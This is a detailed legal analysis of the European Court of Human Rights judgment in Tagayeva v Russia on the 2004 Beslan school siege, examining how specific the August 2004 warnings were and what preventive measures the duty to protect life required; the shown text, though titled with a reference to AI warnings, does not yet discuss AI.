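# Tagayeva v Russia, the duty to act on warnings of mass-casualty attack, and warnings about AI

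## The Beslan attack, the judgment and the duty to protect life

*Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) is a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights about the terrorist attack on a school in Beslan, a town of about 35,000 people in North Ossetia, in southern Russia. The attack lasted from 1 to 3 September 2004 and killed more than 330 people, over 180 of them children. The Court held that Russia had violated the right to life in several ways, including by doing too little to prevent the attack. The authorities had had information for at least several days that an armed group planned to strike a school in the area on 1 September. The judgment therefore bears on when a warning of mass death obliges a State to act. The same question arises when scientists warn about natural hazards and when developers of artificial intelligence (AI) warn about their own systems.

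### The Convention and the Osman test

The Court sits in Strasbourg and applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty between the member States of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. People who believe that a State has violated their Convention rights can bring an application against it, normally after trying the remedies available in that State. A judgment binds the State concerned, and the Committee of Ministers, in which the member States' governments sit, supervises its compliance.

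Article 2 of the Convention begins, "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." Most of what follows restrains the State's own agents, who may use lethal force only where it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to quell a riot. From the opening words the Court has also derived positive obligations, which are duties on the State to take steps to protect life as well as not to take it.

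The operational duty requires concrete protective measures against a particular known threat, for instance guarding a person whom someone has threatened to kill. The separate regulatory duty requires laws, supervision and procedures that protect life from a dangerous activity in general, and it applies before anyone has identified a particular threat.

The test for a breach of the operational duty comes from *Osman v. the United Kingdom*, a 1998 judgment about a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil and shot the boy's father dead. The police in that case had not breached the duty, but the test that the Court set out there has governed such complaints ever since. In the Beslan case the Court restated it in a single long sentence, which contains these elements:

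- The authorities "knew, or ought to have known at the time" of a risk. Officials cannot plead ignorance of something they should have found out, but the judges look at the position as it stood then.
- The risk was "real and immediate".
- It was a risk to the life of "identified individuals".
- It came "from the criminal acts of a third party".
- The authorities failed to take measures within their powers which, judged reasonably, "might have been expected to avoid that risk".

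All of these must be present. The last one sets a standard of reasonable effort. It requires only that the measures "might have been expected" to avoid the risk, not proof that they would have stopped the attack, and it covers only steps the authorities had the power to take. In applying the test to Beslan, the Court loosened the wording slightly to include measures that could be expected to avoid the risk "or at least mitigate" it. A State may therefore be in breach for failing to reduce the danger, even if nobody can show that it could have eliminated it.

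The words "identified individuals" are harder to apply, because they fit a threatened witness better than a crowd of schoolchildren whose names appeared in no police file. The Court recalled that the obligation may extend beyond people identifiable in advance to "general protection to society". That line of cases goes back to *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), in which prisoners on leave had murdered a man. The Court then described the identified individuals in Beslan as the pupils, staff and visitors of School No. 1 on the day. But in its conclusion it referred to the "potential target population" at school celebrations in the area, a much larger group. The applicants had proposed an intermediate group, a "sufficiently identifiable class" of children, families and teachers at reasonably identifiable schools. The judges did not expressly choose among these descriptions. At a minimum, the duty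 can protect people whom the authorities know only by the place and occasion that will bring them together.

The Court began its analysis by warning against hindsight and acknowledging how hard it is for States to fight terrorism. It separated political choices, which it does not supervise, from operational ones that directly affect people's rights, and said that the strictness of its review would depend on how much control the authorities had over the situation.

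### The attack

On the morning of 1 September 2004 School No. 1 held its ceremony for the Day of Knowledge, which opens the Russian school year. More than 1,200 people stood in the courtyard, many of them parents who had brought younger children. One unarmed police officer was present. At about 9.05 a.m. at least 32 attackers with machine guns and explosives surrounded the crowd. They were part of the Chechen separatist movement, which had carried out a series of attacks in Russia that year. Around a hundred people escaped. The attackers forced the rest into the building and held most of them in a gymnasium of some 250 square metres. By one count, which some sources dispute, there were 1,128 hostages, about 800 of them children. Within two hours the attackers had rigged the gymnasium with home-made bombs, several of which hung on a chain above the hostages' heads.

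On the first day the attackers killed sixteen men. From the second day they refused the hostages water. They demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya and recognise Chechen independence. The only outsider they let in to talk was Ruslan Aushev, a former president of the neighbouring republic of Ingushetia, who left with about 26 mothers and babies.

At 1.03 p.m. on 3 September an explosion hit the upper part of the gymnasium, and another followed twenty seconds later. Their cause is disputed. The official investigation blamed the attackers' bombs, while Yuri Savelyev, a weapons expert and member of the Russian parliament, argued that the first blast came from outside. The Court did not settle the question. Hostages climbed out through a hole in the wall, the attackers fired at them, and the security forces stormed the school. Fire spread through the gymnasium and its roof fell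 in. More than 750 survivors were injured. The authorities captured one attacker, Nurpashi Kulayev, who received a life sentence.

### The judgment

Survivors and bereaved relatives lodged seven applications between 2007 and 2011, at first in the names of 447 people. In its admissibility decision, *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2015), the Court refused the Russian Government's request to pass the case to the Grand Chamber, which has seventeen judges and hears the most important cases. A Chamber of seven judges delivered the judgment on 13 April 2017, by which time there were 409 applicants. The Court refused the Government's second request for the Grand Chamber, and the judgment became final on 18 September 2017.

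The Chamber found four breaches of Article 2:

| Breach | Vote | Applications covered |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent the threat to life | Unanimous | All seven |
| Failure to investigate effectively | Unanimous | All seven |
| Poor planning and control of the rescue operation | Five to two | Five of the seven |
| More lethal force than was absolutely necessary | Five to two | Five of the seven |

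The Court noted that the investigation never established why about a third of the victims had died. Investigators drew up no full inventory of the weapons that the security forces had used, and they withheld key expert reports from the families. The Court also faulted the planning of the rescue because there was no clear command. The Russian Government formally appointed the headquarters in charge some thirty hours after the siege began, and several officials listed as members later testified that they had taken no part in its meetings and had not known how many hostages there were. The judges accepted the decision to storm the building once the explosions had happened, but they condemned the firing of grenade launchers, flame-throwers and a tank gun at a school where, on the evidence, hostages and attackers were still mixed together. The regulatory duty also applied, since Russian anti-terrorism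 law set no real limits on the choice of weapons and gave those taking part near-blanket immunity, and the Court treated that gap as a factor in the breach.

Judges Hajiyev and Dedov dissented on the rescue and on the use of force. They thought the commanders had faced a situation beyond anyone's control, and that the evidence about when the heavy weapons were fired was too contradictory to support the majority's finding. But they expressly agreed with the majority on prevention, which they called "the most important issue in the present case". Dedov was the judge elected for Russia, so his agreement makes it hard to attribute the prevention finding to hostility towards Russia or to a disagreement about how soldiers should fight.

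Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, who dissented only on a separate complaint about remedies, described the finding on prevention as "novel". Gavron and Clifford (2017) used the same word in *Victims placed at the centre in Beslan School Siege Judgment*. Their organisation, the European Human Rights Advocacy Centre, represented some of the applicants, so they had reason to stress the importance of the case, but the description is accurate in a narrow sense. The test was nearly twenty years old, but its application to a terrorist attack of this size, and to victims whom nobody had named beforehand, was new. A similar complaint about the 2002 Moscow theatre siege had failed at the admissibility stage because the Court saw no evidence that the authorities had specific information in advance.

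From here on only the prevention breach matters, since it alone concerns what a State must do with a warning before the harm occurs.

### Avsanova and the question of compliance

Thirty-nine more survivors and relatives applied to the Court in 2012, which led to a second judgment, *Avsanova and Others v. Russia*, on 11 January 2022. The Government asked the Court to reconsider its request to refer *Tagayeva* to the Grand Chamber. The judges replied that the earlier judgment was final and that they saw no reason to depart from it. They repeated the prevention finding almost word for word, including the central statement that the authorities had "sufficiently specific information" at least several days before the attack. They also found all four breaches again, this time unanimously.

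*Avsanova* confirms the earlier prevention finding and shows that the Court regards it as settled law. A Committee of three judges decided the case, as happens when the Court's case-law already settles the legal question. Because the attack and, in substance, the evidence were the same, the judgment gives no guidance on how the test would apply to a vaguer warning or a different kind of danger.

Russia's first response to the 2017 judgment was hostile. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Russia found in violation of the right to life over Beslan School*, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, reportedly called its wording "absolutely unacceptable" for a country that had suffered repeated terrorist attacks. This objection does not really answer the finding on prevention, in which the Court relied on those earlier attacks as a reason the authorities should have taken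 the threat seriously. Gavron and Clifford noted at the time that amendments to Russian law in December 2015 let the Government ask the Constitutional Court to declare a Strasbourg judgment impossible to implement.

The Court awarded €10,000 for each close relative who had died and between €3,000 and €7,000 for survivors, depending on their injuries, for a total of almost €3 million. It also indicated measures to prevent a repetition. It called for clear legal rules on the use of lethal force in security operations, better training, and adequate arrangements for cooperation between military, security and civilian authorities. It said that the criminal investigation, which was still open, should establish how the security forces had come to use indiscriminate weapons and should give the victims access to the key documents. None of these measures dealt directly with how the police should handle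 future warnings of an attack. The Court left the choice of means largely to Russia, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers.

Russia's record on the investigation is poor. In December 2017 victims asked the investigators to examine the use of indiscriminate weapons, as the judgment required. The Court recorded in *Avsanova* that the investigators refused within three weeks, relying on decisions from 2004 and 2006 not to prosecute commanders and servicemen. The 2017 judgment had already criticised those decisions as lacking any objective basis. An official then extended the inquiry to June 2019, and it was still pending when the Court gave its second judgment. An undated Council of Europe list of the main Russian cases places *Tagayeva* under "enhanced supervision", the stricter of the Committee of Ministers' two procedures. It is unclear whether Russia has paid the awards.

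Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, after the Council of Europe expelled it for invading Ukraine. It must still carry out the Court's judgments, as the Committee of Ministers reiterated in *Khashiyev and Akayeva group v. Russian Federation* (2024), a decision on other judgments against Russia. The Committee also confirmed that it continues to supervise their execution, but it has little power to make a State that has left comply. The Court's interpretation of Article 2 does not depend on Russia's cooperation, and the Court can apply it to any of the forty-six States that remain parties.

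## What the Russian authorities knew, and why it was specific enough

Russia's breach of the duty to prevent the attack depended on what its officials knew before 1 September 2004. Most of the evidence consists of telexes, orders and a decree that the interior ministries of two neighbouring republics, North Ossetia and Ingushetia, sent to their own police stations in the second half of August. In the papers that the European Court of Human Rights describes, no official named School No. 1 or the town of Beslan, but the Court still held that the authorities had "sufficiently specific information". Its reasons show how much a warning must contain before the operational duty applies.

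### The papers of August 2004

Officials wrote these papers during a year of repeated attacks, for which Shamil Basayev, the underground leader of the Chechen separatists, either claimed responsibility or was blamed. In February a suicide bomber killed more than forty people on the Moscow underground, and in May a bomb in a Grozny stadium killed the president of Chechnya, Akhmat Kadyrov. On 21 and 22 June a large armed group attacked Nazran, the biggest town in Ingushetia. More than ninety people died, and the attackers looted an ammunition warehouse. Two airliners exploded in flight on 24 August, killing ninety. On 31 August another suicide bomber killed ten people at a Moscow underground station.

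During July and August the federal Interior Ministry and the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency, issued directives about a heightened terrorist threat in the North Caucasus. The Court gives little detail about the earliest of them. The papers from the two republics are more informative:

| Date | Issuer and document | The threat that officials had in mind |
|---|---|---|
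| 18 August | North Ossetian Interior Ministry, telex no. 1751 | Fighters gathering in the border forest and planning to take hostages at a civilian site in North Ossetia |
| 22 August | Ingush Interior Ministry, Order no. 611 | A terrorist threat to public security, with all staff on heightened alert until further notice |
| 25 August | Ingush Interior Ministry, Order no. 617 | Possible attacks on schools and other educational facilities |
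| 25, 27 and 28 August | North Ossetian Interior Ministry, three telexes | Heightened threats in the region and the need for security on the Day of Knowledge |
| 27 August | North Ossetian Interior Ministry, Decree no. 500 | Terrorist acts and hostage-taking at Day of Knowledge gatherings near the Ingush border |
| 31 August | Ingush Interior Ministry, directive to all districts | A possible terrorist act in educational facilities at the opening of the school year |

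Telex no. 1751 is the most important. In it the North Ossetian ministry told all its local departments that fighters were moving from the plains of Ingushetia and Chechnya into the wooded mountains along the border. It said they would "presumably" meet in mid-August, and that afterwards they intended to carry out an attack in North Ossetia like the one at Budennovsk, a town in southern Russia where Basayev's men had seized a hospital in 1995. They planned to take hostages at a "civilian object" and demand that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. The ministry added that a large sum in foreign currency had apparently come from Turkey, and it asked the departments to take preventive measures.

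Two weeks before the attack, officials already had a method, a republic, an assembly area and the main political demand the attackers later made. They had no date, and the target could as easily have been a hospital or a theatre as a school.

The first Ingush order, on 22 August, was still about finding the fighters. The ministry told its district chiefs to ask municipalities, hunters and forest workers to look out for suspicious men, and to check any lorry that could carry illicit cargo. On 25 August the ministry turned its attention to schools. A request to local police stations may have mentioned the Day of Knowledge on 24 August, but the source for that date is a report by forensic experts appointed by the Russian investigators. A Russian court later declared the report invalid because of serious procedural breaches.

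On 27 August the North Ossetian ministry issued Decree no. 500 on public order at Day of Knowledge events across the republic, which included measures against hostage-taking at these events in settlements along the Ingush border. An official who read it together with the telex of 18 August had the type of attack, the type of target, the day and the approximate place, five days before the attack. The Ingush directive of 31 August also cited "operative information", meaning police or security intelligence, as the basis for the concern about schools.

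The information was divided between offices. The North Ossetian ministry expected the attack in its own republic, while the Ingush ministry was writing to districts that had their own schools to protect. The Court treated the papers of both republics as the combined knowledge of the Russian authorities. That approach suits the Convention, under which the respondent is the State rather than a particular police force, but it attributes more knowledge to the State than any single officer may have had.

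Officials who testified at the trial of Nurpashi Kulayev, the captured attacker, disagreed about how good the information had been. Mr Aydarov, the former head of the district police in Beslan, told the court that in August the police had learned of armed groups gathering near Psedakh, an Ingush village. Investigators later placed the attackers' camp between Psedakh and the next village. General Koryakov, the former head of the FSB in Ingushetia, accepted that there had been fairly precise information about terrorist groups in Ingushetia that summer, but denied that any of it concerned the Malgobek District, where Psedakh lies. The head of the FSB in Beslan said he had not known of the Interior Ministry's telexes.

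All of them had reasons to slant their evidence. Aydarov faced a charge of negligence and wanted to show that he had reacted, while the FSB men were answering for an agency that had missed the group. In its reasoning on prevention, the Court cited Aydarov's testimony but did not discuss Koryakov's denial. It found that the group had trained in Ingushetia for at least some days "with the knowledge of the authorities". This is the factual finding most open to dispute, because telex no. 1751 mentioned only the border forest, not Malgobek.

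Alexander Dzasokhov, then president of North Ossetia, testified that the heightened threat was evident before the attack, but that too much poor-quality information in circulation had made it hard to react. Anyone who acts on intelligence faces this problem, because a report that looks decisive after an attack may have arrived among many others that came to nothing. The Court had begun its analysis by warning against hindsight, so it needed evidence of how the threat had looked at the time.

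### How the State's own orders proved its knowledge

The orders themselves supplied that evidence. A ministry that tells its police to guard school ceremonies against hostage-takers has already judged, without hindsight, that such an attack is possible. The judges therefore did not have to assess raw intelligence or guess how a careful officer would have read it. The orders also partly answer Dzasokhov, because however many poor reports there were, the ministries had judged that this threat called for instructions to every district.

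Gavron and Clifford called Russia's disclosure of the directives unusual for a case about the North Caucasus. They explained that Russia had produced them to show that it had taken preventive measures. The judges then concluded from the same papers that the authorities had known of the threat.

Their account needs a small correction, because not all of the proof came from the Government. The applicants submitted documents, including the Ingush orders, from the trial of two police chiefs from Malgobek charged with failing to spot the group. A jury acquitted both men in 2007. The acquittal is consistent with the finding in Strasbourg, because the jury decided whether two individuals were guilty of a crime, while the Court decided whether the State as a whole had met its duty.

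According to the Court's summary of its submissions, the Government never claimed to have been unaware of the threat. It argued that the Interior Ministry and other federal authorities had taken every necessary precaution "in relation to the expected terrorist attack", and it blamed the local police. By calling the attack "expected", the Government largely conceded foreknowledge. It also had ample opportunity to contest the telex and the decree before the judgment, because they had been in the record since at least the admissibility decision of June 2015, where the Court set them out almost word for word. *Tagayeva* is therefore a strong precedent on what follows from a warning that officials admit they took seriously, but it is less helpful where a government says it reasonably dismissed the warning.

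One could object that the orders are weaker evidence of foreknowledge than they appear. The Day of Knowledge comes every year, and a senior officer testified that patrol police had attended the ceremony at School No. 1 in earlier years. A ministry might issue instructions about school security each August without any intelligence behind them. If ordinary precautions counted as proof of foreknowledge, States would be worse off in court for having taken them, and officials would learn to put less in writing.

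The objection fails for Beslan because an annual reminder about holiday policing would not single out hostage-taking in settlements near one border, or follow a telex about fighters massing at that border. But it is a fair objection to using the method elsewhere, because a general instruction to be vigilant shows only that officials knew of a kind of danger.

Two rules partly offset the incentive to keep quiet. In another part of the judgment, on the use of force, the Court recalled that it may draw strong inferences against a government that withholds crucial documents. The Osman test also covers what the authorities ought to have known. But neither rule helps applicants much if they cannot show that any relevant document exists.

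### The Court's premises

The Court asked whether officials, with the information they had, could have concluded that lives were at "real and immediate risk". This gives the phrase "sufficiently specific" its meaning. Information reaches the required level when officials could draw that conclusion from it, even if much is still missing. In the Beslan case the judges relied on the following points:

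1. **Area.** The danger lay along the border between Ingushetia and North Ossetia. On the Ingush side the Court pointed to the forest of the Malgobek District, and on the North Ossetian side to the adjoining areas, including the district around Beslan.
2. **Method.** Officials expected terrorists to take hostages at a civilian site.
3. **Target and date.** In several papers from late August officials connected the attack with the opening of the school year on 1 September, when every school brings together its pupils and staff and many parents come too.
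4. **Official assessment.** The authorities had considered the threat imminent enough to put local forces on high alert, and both ministries had ordered preventive measures.
5. **Earlier attacks.** Chechen separatists had committed at least three similar mass hostage-takings in the previous ten years, each with heavy loss of life.

Taken together, these points confirmed a real and immediate risk to life. The Court did not rank them or call any one of them essential. Its description of the information grew firmer as the reasoning went on, from "at least some degree of information" to "relatively specific advance information" and finally to "sufficiently specific information". The Court used only the last phrase in stating its legal conclusion. So far as the papers show, officials did not know the attackers' names or number, their route, the town or the hour.

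The earlier attacks were evidence about the separatists rather than about Beslan. The Court used them to show that the authorities already knew that the separatists were ruthless and attacked the most vulnerable civilians to draw attention to Chechnya. In June 1995 Basayev's group captured over 1,500 people in the hospital at Budennovsk. In January 1996 another group seized a maternity ward, among other targets, in Kizlyar, Dagestan. In October 2002 a third took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre during a popular show for young people.

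The earlier attacks made the telex of 18 August easier to believe, since it described the same movement using the same method for the same purpose. They also showed how many people might die. In its conclusion the Court reasoned that the intelligence had compared the threat to past attacks with heavy casualties, and that "a threat of this kind" clearly indicated a real and immediate risk, so the likely scale of the harm was part of its reasoning on risk. The Court also mentioned the threat's magnitude, predictability and imminence when it explained why protection should have covered all the schools in the districts concerned. The judgment does not settle whether a larger threat could make up for vaguer information.

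The applicants commissioned an assessment from two British specialists, Ralph Roche, a solicitor and consultant on policing and human rights, and George McCauley, a former head of the Special Operations Branch of the Police Service of Northern Ireland. In their 2014 report, which the Court summarises, they classed the threat as real because the authorities' orders and telexes had verified it, and as immediate because the information pointed to a particular day. They also narrowed down the place further than any official had. They reasoned that Beslan was the largest town in North Ossetia within twenty kilometres of the border with the Malgobek District, so it and the other towns nearby were plainly under threat of an attack on a school on 1 September.

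Roche and McCauley also thought that even the "sanitised versions" of the intelligence in the telexes were so detailed that the authorities might have had an informant inside the group, and might have been intercepting its communications as well. On that basis they spoke of a "high degree of foreseeability". The inference is reasonable, because few people outside the group would have known of a planned meeting and of the demands that were to follow the attack. But they were working from open sources, and the telex contains hedges ("presumably", "apparently") that would fit second-hand information equally well. Even an informant close to the leaders might not have learned the target, because, according to the investigation, the group's commander told his men about the attack only on 31 August.

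The Court did not rest its finding on this theory. It noted the experts' point that more information should have been available from covert sources, but relied "in any event" on what the documents showed. The breach therefore depends on what the authorities actually knew. If the judges had needed the supposed informant, the finding would have been about what the authorities ought to have discovered, and would have been much easier to attack.

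### The contrast with the Moscow theatre siege

In *Tagayeva*, the Court compared the case with *Finogenov and Others v. Russia*, which concerned the 2002 theatre siege. It recalled that the prevention complaint in *Finogenov* had failed because there was "no evidence" of specific information about the attack beforehand.

By October 2002, after the hostage-takings at Budennovsk and Kizlyar, the Russian authorities knew that Chechen separatists seized large numbers of civilians and might do so again. That knowledge was not enough for the complaint about that month's Moscow theatre siege to succeed, so it seems that a record of earlier attacks cannot trigger the operational duty without some information about a new one. The Court did not state this as a rule, but its two decisions are hard to reconcile on any other basis. In the Beslan case, the earlier attacks added weight to intelligence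 the authorities already had.

The difference between the two cases may partly reflect what was disclosed. In the theatre siege case, the finding of "no evidence" of specific information concerned what the applicants could prove, and Russian files may have contained warnings that nobody disclosed. The judges saw no specific information in that case, while in Tagayeva they saw an area, a method, a type of target and a date. Neither decision shows how the court would rule if a government had only two or three of these details.

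### Who was at risk

The Court described the people in danger in more than one way and never said which description should govern. The choice matters for any later case in which the victims are a large and shifting group.

The narrowest description of the people at risk comes from the Court's framing of its question, "the pupils, staff and visitors of school no. 1". Nobody could have identified these people beforehand as the intended victims. The papers did not name their school, and even a full school register would have missed many of them. The crowd included 859 pupils, sixty teachers and staff, and their relatives, among them dozens of children under six who had come partly because several kindergartens in the town were closed that day. If the applicants had needed to prove that officials knew these particular people were the target, they would have lost. The phrase makes better sense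 as a description of the people who were harmed, and the Court then asked whether the known risk had extended to them.

The other extreme is the duty of "general protection to society" that goes back to *Mastromatteo*. A State that lets a dangerous prisoner out on leave has had control over the source of the danger, so it is natural to ask whether it took care to protect anyone he might harm. Russia had no such control over the fighters in the forest. The Court did not use the phrase again when it turned to the facts. Most of its reasoning concerned the place, the date and the type of target, which would hardly matter if Russia owed the duty equally to everyone in the country. The Court expected protective measures to cover schools "in the districts concerned".

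The phrase "potential target population", used in the conclusion, fits the reasoning best. This population included the schoolchildren and those accompanying them at Day of Knowledge celebrations in the area. They were unnamed, but the information identified them by where they would be, on what day and why. The applicants' phrase, a "sufficiently identifiable class", comes close to this, although the judges did not adopt it. This reading also fits Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's remark that the prevention finding was novel, since there would have been little new in protecting people whom the police could have listed.

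On this reading, the Court treated the threat to the whole population as a real and immediate risk, and it expected protection wide enough to cover that population. A judge who looked only at School No. 1 might have called the danger too remote. For illustration, if an attack was certain and the threatened area had fifty schools, all equally likely to be the target, each would have faced a one in fifty chance of being attacked.

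The phrase "identified individuals" in the Osman test still limits the duty, even when it covers every family at every school in several districts. The limit now depends on whether the information allows the authorities to tell whom they should protect, and in *Finogenov* the evidence did not allow even that. How large such a population may be remains uncertain. The Court gave no figure and did not explain how its descriptions fitted together, so later judges could confine the finding to a vulnerable group at a known event.

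### What "immediate" meant

The Court used "immediate" more broadly than everyday speech does, applying it to an attack that was still days away. It found that the authorities had the necessary information "at least several days in advance", and it cited the high alert and the link with 1 September as signs of urgency.

The length of the warning depends on which document is counted as the first. The telex of 18 August came fourteen days before the attack, the Ingush order about schools seven days before, and Decree no. 500 five days before. Because the Court's conclusion refers to both an educational facility and 1 September, the authorities had the full set of facts some five to seven days before the attack. The words "at least" leave open whether the duty had begun earlier. It may have, since the Court also criticised the authorities for not trying to deal with the group while it was training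 in Ingushetia, and that criticism did not depend on what the group planned to attack.

Treating a risk as immediate days before an attack also makes the duty practical. If a risk became immediate only when the attackers arrived, the police would have no time to take the measures that the test requires. The Court considered that the relatively specific information gave the authorities sufficient control "at least in the days immediately preceding" the ceremony, and it judged them more strictly because of that control. Officials knew from the date when the danger would peak and how long they had to prepare.

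The Court did not say how far ahead a risk can lie and still be immediate, and the facts of this case did not require it to. An attack planned for a known day a year later would satisfy the experts' definition, which required a specific day. It would fit less well with the Court's emphasis on imminence and on forces already on alert.

### Taking the pieces away

The Court did not say which parts of the information were essential to its finding. One can test this by removing the date, the type of target and the area in turn, and asking whether the finding would still stand. The analysis below is reasoning from the judgment, not case-law.

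Suppose first that officials had known an armed group was assembling in the border forest to seize a school in North Ossetia, but not when it would attack. The risk could still have been immediate, because the preparations were under way. The Interior Ministry's forces in southern Russia went on alert on 22 August, before any of the recorded instructions about schools, so officials evidently thought the matter urgent without knowing the day. But no police force could guard every school for the whole school year. The case for a breach would therefore have rested less on the missing guards at School No. 1 and more on the failure to find the group and watch the roads. The finding would probably have survived on that narrower basis.

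Removing the type of target from the warning is harder, because anyone who expected a mass hostage-taking on 1 September, the Day of Knowledge, would think of schools. A proper test has to go back to 18 August, when officials knew of a planned attack on some civilian site in North Ossetia but knew neither the date nor the type of target. The "potential target population" would then have been more or less the entire republic, and hard to distinguish from society in general. There would have been little basis for a duty to guard particular buildings.

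Even so, the authorities could have gone after the attackers. Judges Hajiyev and Dedov dissented on the rescue but agreed on prevention, and their brief reasons for agreeing mention neither the school year nor the date. For them it was enough that the authorities knew the threat was real and that the group had gathered in a forested area to prepare its next attack. On that view, good information about the attackers can make up for poor information about the victims, at least where the State is faulted for failing to intercept the attackers.

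The finding depends most on the authorities' knowledge of the area. Without it, officials would have known only that a group somewhere in Russia meant to seize a school on 1 September. They would not have known which forest to search or which border roads to check, and the threatened population would have been everyone attending a ceremony at any school in the country. The risk to each school would have been very small even if an attack was certain. A national warning to schools and parents would still have been easy to give, and a court might fault a government that did not give one. But most of the Court's criticisms, such as that the attackers travelled unhindered from the Ingush border to Beslan, would not have applied, because no one would have known which journey to stop.

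## What the State should have done with the information

Russia's knowledge of the threat met only the first half of the Osman test for a breach of Article 2. The European Court of Human Rights also had to decide whether the authorities had taken measures within their powers that could reasonably be expected to avoid or at least mitigate the risk. Given the size of the threat, the judges expected some protection at all the schools in the districts concerned, and other steps to "detect, deter and neutralise" the attackers with as little risk to life as possible.

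The Court accepted that the authorities had taken some measures. The police had organised vehicle checks on the roads between Ingushetia and North Ossetia. The interior ministries of both republics had also issued orders that amounted to a sensible plan, but very little of it was in operation on the morning of 1 September.

### From the camp to the school

The first failure was in Ingushetia, where the group camped and trained close to a village and a major local road. The Court found nothing in the material before it to indicate any attempt to deal with the threat there. That is slightly too strong, because the Ingush ministry had told its police to look out for suspicious men, and the head of the Malgobek police had issued a matching order the next day. Mr Aydarov, the police chief in Beslan, testified that officers on both sides of the border had taken steps that produced no known result.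 But the Court had no evidence of any operation against the group. A commission of the North Ossetian parliament suggested that the presidential election in Chechnya on 29 August had diverted the police, who then paid no real attention to other threats.

Aydarov's district had 57 kilometres of border with Ingushetia, most of it unguarded. The police had closed many of the small roads through the fields, but local people often removed the barriers because the closures inconvenienced them. North Ossetia's deputy interior minister admitted that his ministry lacked the staff and money to watch the crossing points.

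At about 7.30 a.m. on 1 September a police major stopped the lorry carrying the attackers near the border village of Khurikau. They took his pistol, put him in the back of his own car and drove both vehicles to Beslan. More than thirty armed men and women covered at least 35 kilometres at a fairly busy time of the morning, and he was the only officer they met. About ninety minutes passed between his capture and the seizure of the school, and no alarm went out.

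School No. 1 was next to the district police station. A senior officer testified that police had inspected the building at about 8 a.m., possibly with a dog, though proper records of this were missing. Fatima D., the only officer at the ceremony, had no gun, mobile phone or radio. She testified that a colleague had failed to turn up. At about 8.50 a.m. a mother told her that a strange lorry was standing nearby. She went out to look, heard a suspicious noise and ran upstairs to the staffroom to telephone the station, but several attackers surrounded her as she picked up the receiver.

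The patrol police who had guarded the ceremony in earlier years were absent. The applicants cited testimony that officers had instead received orders to line the route of President Dzasokhov's convoy through the town. The Court concluded that security at the school was lower than usual.

Decree no. 500 had required district police chiefs to inform school administrations, prepare a plan for each gathering and brief their officers in person. The Court found no information that anyone had warned the school or the civilian authorities. The families knew nothing of the threat, and many brought small children to what they thought was a festive occasion. Forensic experts appointed by the Russian investigators found that officers at the police station next door had no instructions for an emergency and no plan for extra security at school ceremonies.

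Nobody above the local police was in overall charge. Two bodies might have taken that role. An order of 11 August had created an operational management group in North Ossetia to prevent terrorist acts and manage the resources for doing so, and a counter-terrorism commission for the republic followed on 23 August. At the trial of the captured attacker, the head of the group, Lieutenant-Colonel Tsyban, could not recall any details of its meetings or actions before the attack. A member of the commission could not recall its work either. The Court saw no "discernible effort" to set up a command centre and no sign that Tsyban's group had taken part in the preventive measures. It also could not tell whether regional officials had taken account of the staff shortage on the roads.

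### The experts' three kinds of response

Roche and McCauley, the British specialists whom the applicants had commissioned, argued that a threat so large and so foreseeable should have taken precedence over all others. They divided the authorities' possible responses into target denial, intervention and security.

Target denial means taking away what the attackers want to hit. Their example was to postpone the opening of the school year in a defined area, which they acknowledged would have been unprecedented. It is the only proposal that did not depend on finding or outfighting the group, because there would have been no crowd at the school to seize. But the group would have remained at large, free to choose another target or wait for the new date, so the authorities would still have needed to find it.

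Intervention means moving against the group before it could attack. The experts were cautious about this because they had no inside information and could only speculate. They suggested that the authorities might have held back to protect an informant or to spare the lives of their own forces. Neither reason persuaded them, because the danger was likely to be greater if the group carried out its plan, and the need to protect sources could not justify putting lives at serious risk.

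On security, they called the authorities' approach "essentially passive" and "seriously inadequate". They would have sent large, visible forces to search for the group, set up vehicle checkpoints on the main roads and around likely target towns, and stationed officers at schools. They wrote that these measures could not have guaranteed that the attack would fail, but would have acted as a deterrent and could have impeded the attackers.

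For comparison, they described how the United Kingdom would have responded to a similar threat. Senior police officers would have run a command centre with a clear chain of command and coordinated with army units, counter-terrorism specialists, the security services, and the fire and ambulance services. A government crisis committee would have made sure there were enough resources and a media strategy, and armed officers would have stood in plain view at potential targets.

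The comparison has limits as evidence. It draws on McCauley's experience in Northern Ireland, but the applicants had engaged him, and the Court's summary of the report mentions no British operation in which all this had happened. The Court did not refer to the British model when it explained what Russia lacked, but it described a similar body, one that would handle the threat centrally, prepare responses, allocate resources and stay in constant contact with the teams in the field. A State could set up such a body without copying British institutions.

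### Freedom over tactics, and its limit

Besides cautioning against hindsight, the Court limited its review by allowing the police some discretion over operational decisions, because they have intelligence that the public does not and are usually best placed to decide. This applies especially to counter-terrorism, where the police often face secretive networks whose members are ready to die. Whether to guard the likely targets or go after the attackers was therefore "a question of tactical choice". But the measures the police choose must, judged reasonably, be able to "prevent or minimise the known risk".

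A State that guards its schools need not also raid the camp, and the reverse may also be true. It is in breach if its response as a whole is inadequate to the danger it knows about. Russia could not rely on this freedom to choose because it had not made a defensible choice between the two approaches. The police did not confront the group in the forest, and they left one unarmed officer to protect more than a thousand people.

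Some hindsight probably remained in the Court's reasoning. The Court described the security at School No. 1 in detail because the attack happened there, although no official paper had singled out that school. It did not mention how well the police had guarded other schools in the district that morning. If the police had guarded the other schools properly, the gap at School No. 1 would look more like a lapse by one police station. But the unguarded roads, the undisturbed camp and the lack of central control would have endangered any school in the area, so the finding does not depend on which school was attacked.

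The majority treated active intervention as one option among others, but two judges put it first. Hajiyev and Dedov (2017), who dissented on the rescue but not on prevention, listed in their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* what Russia should have done about the group: locate it, isolate it, keep it away from populated areas and "destroy" its members. They also noted that the authorities had taken no measures in Beslan.

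### Why blaming the local police did not help

The Russian Government claimed that only the local police had failed, and cited the criminal cases against officers in Ingushetia and Beslan as support. In 2006, a commission of the federal parliament similarly called the federal authorities' actions "adequate and correct" and accused the police in Ingushetia of "keeping aloof" from the ministry's orders.

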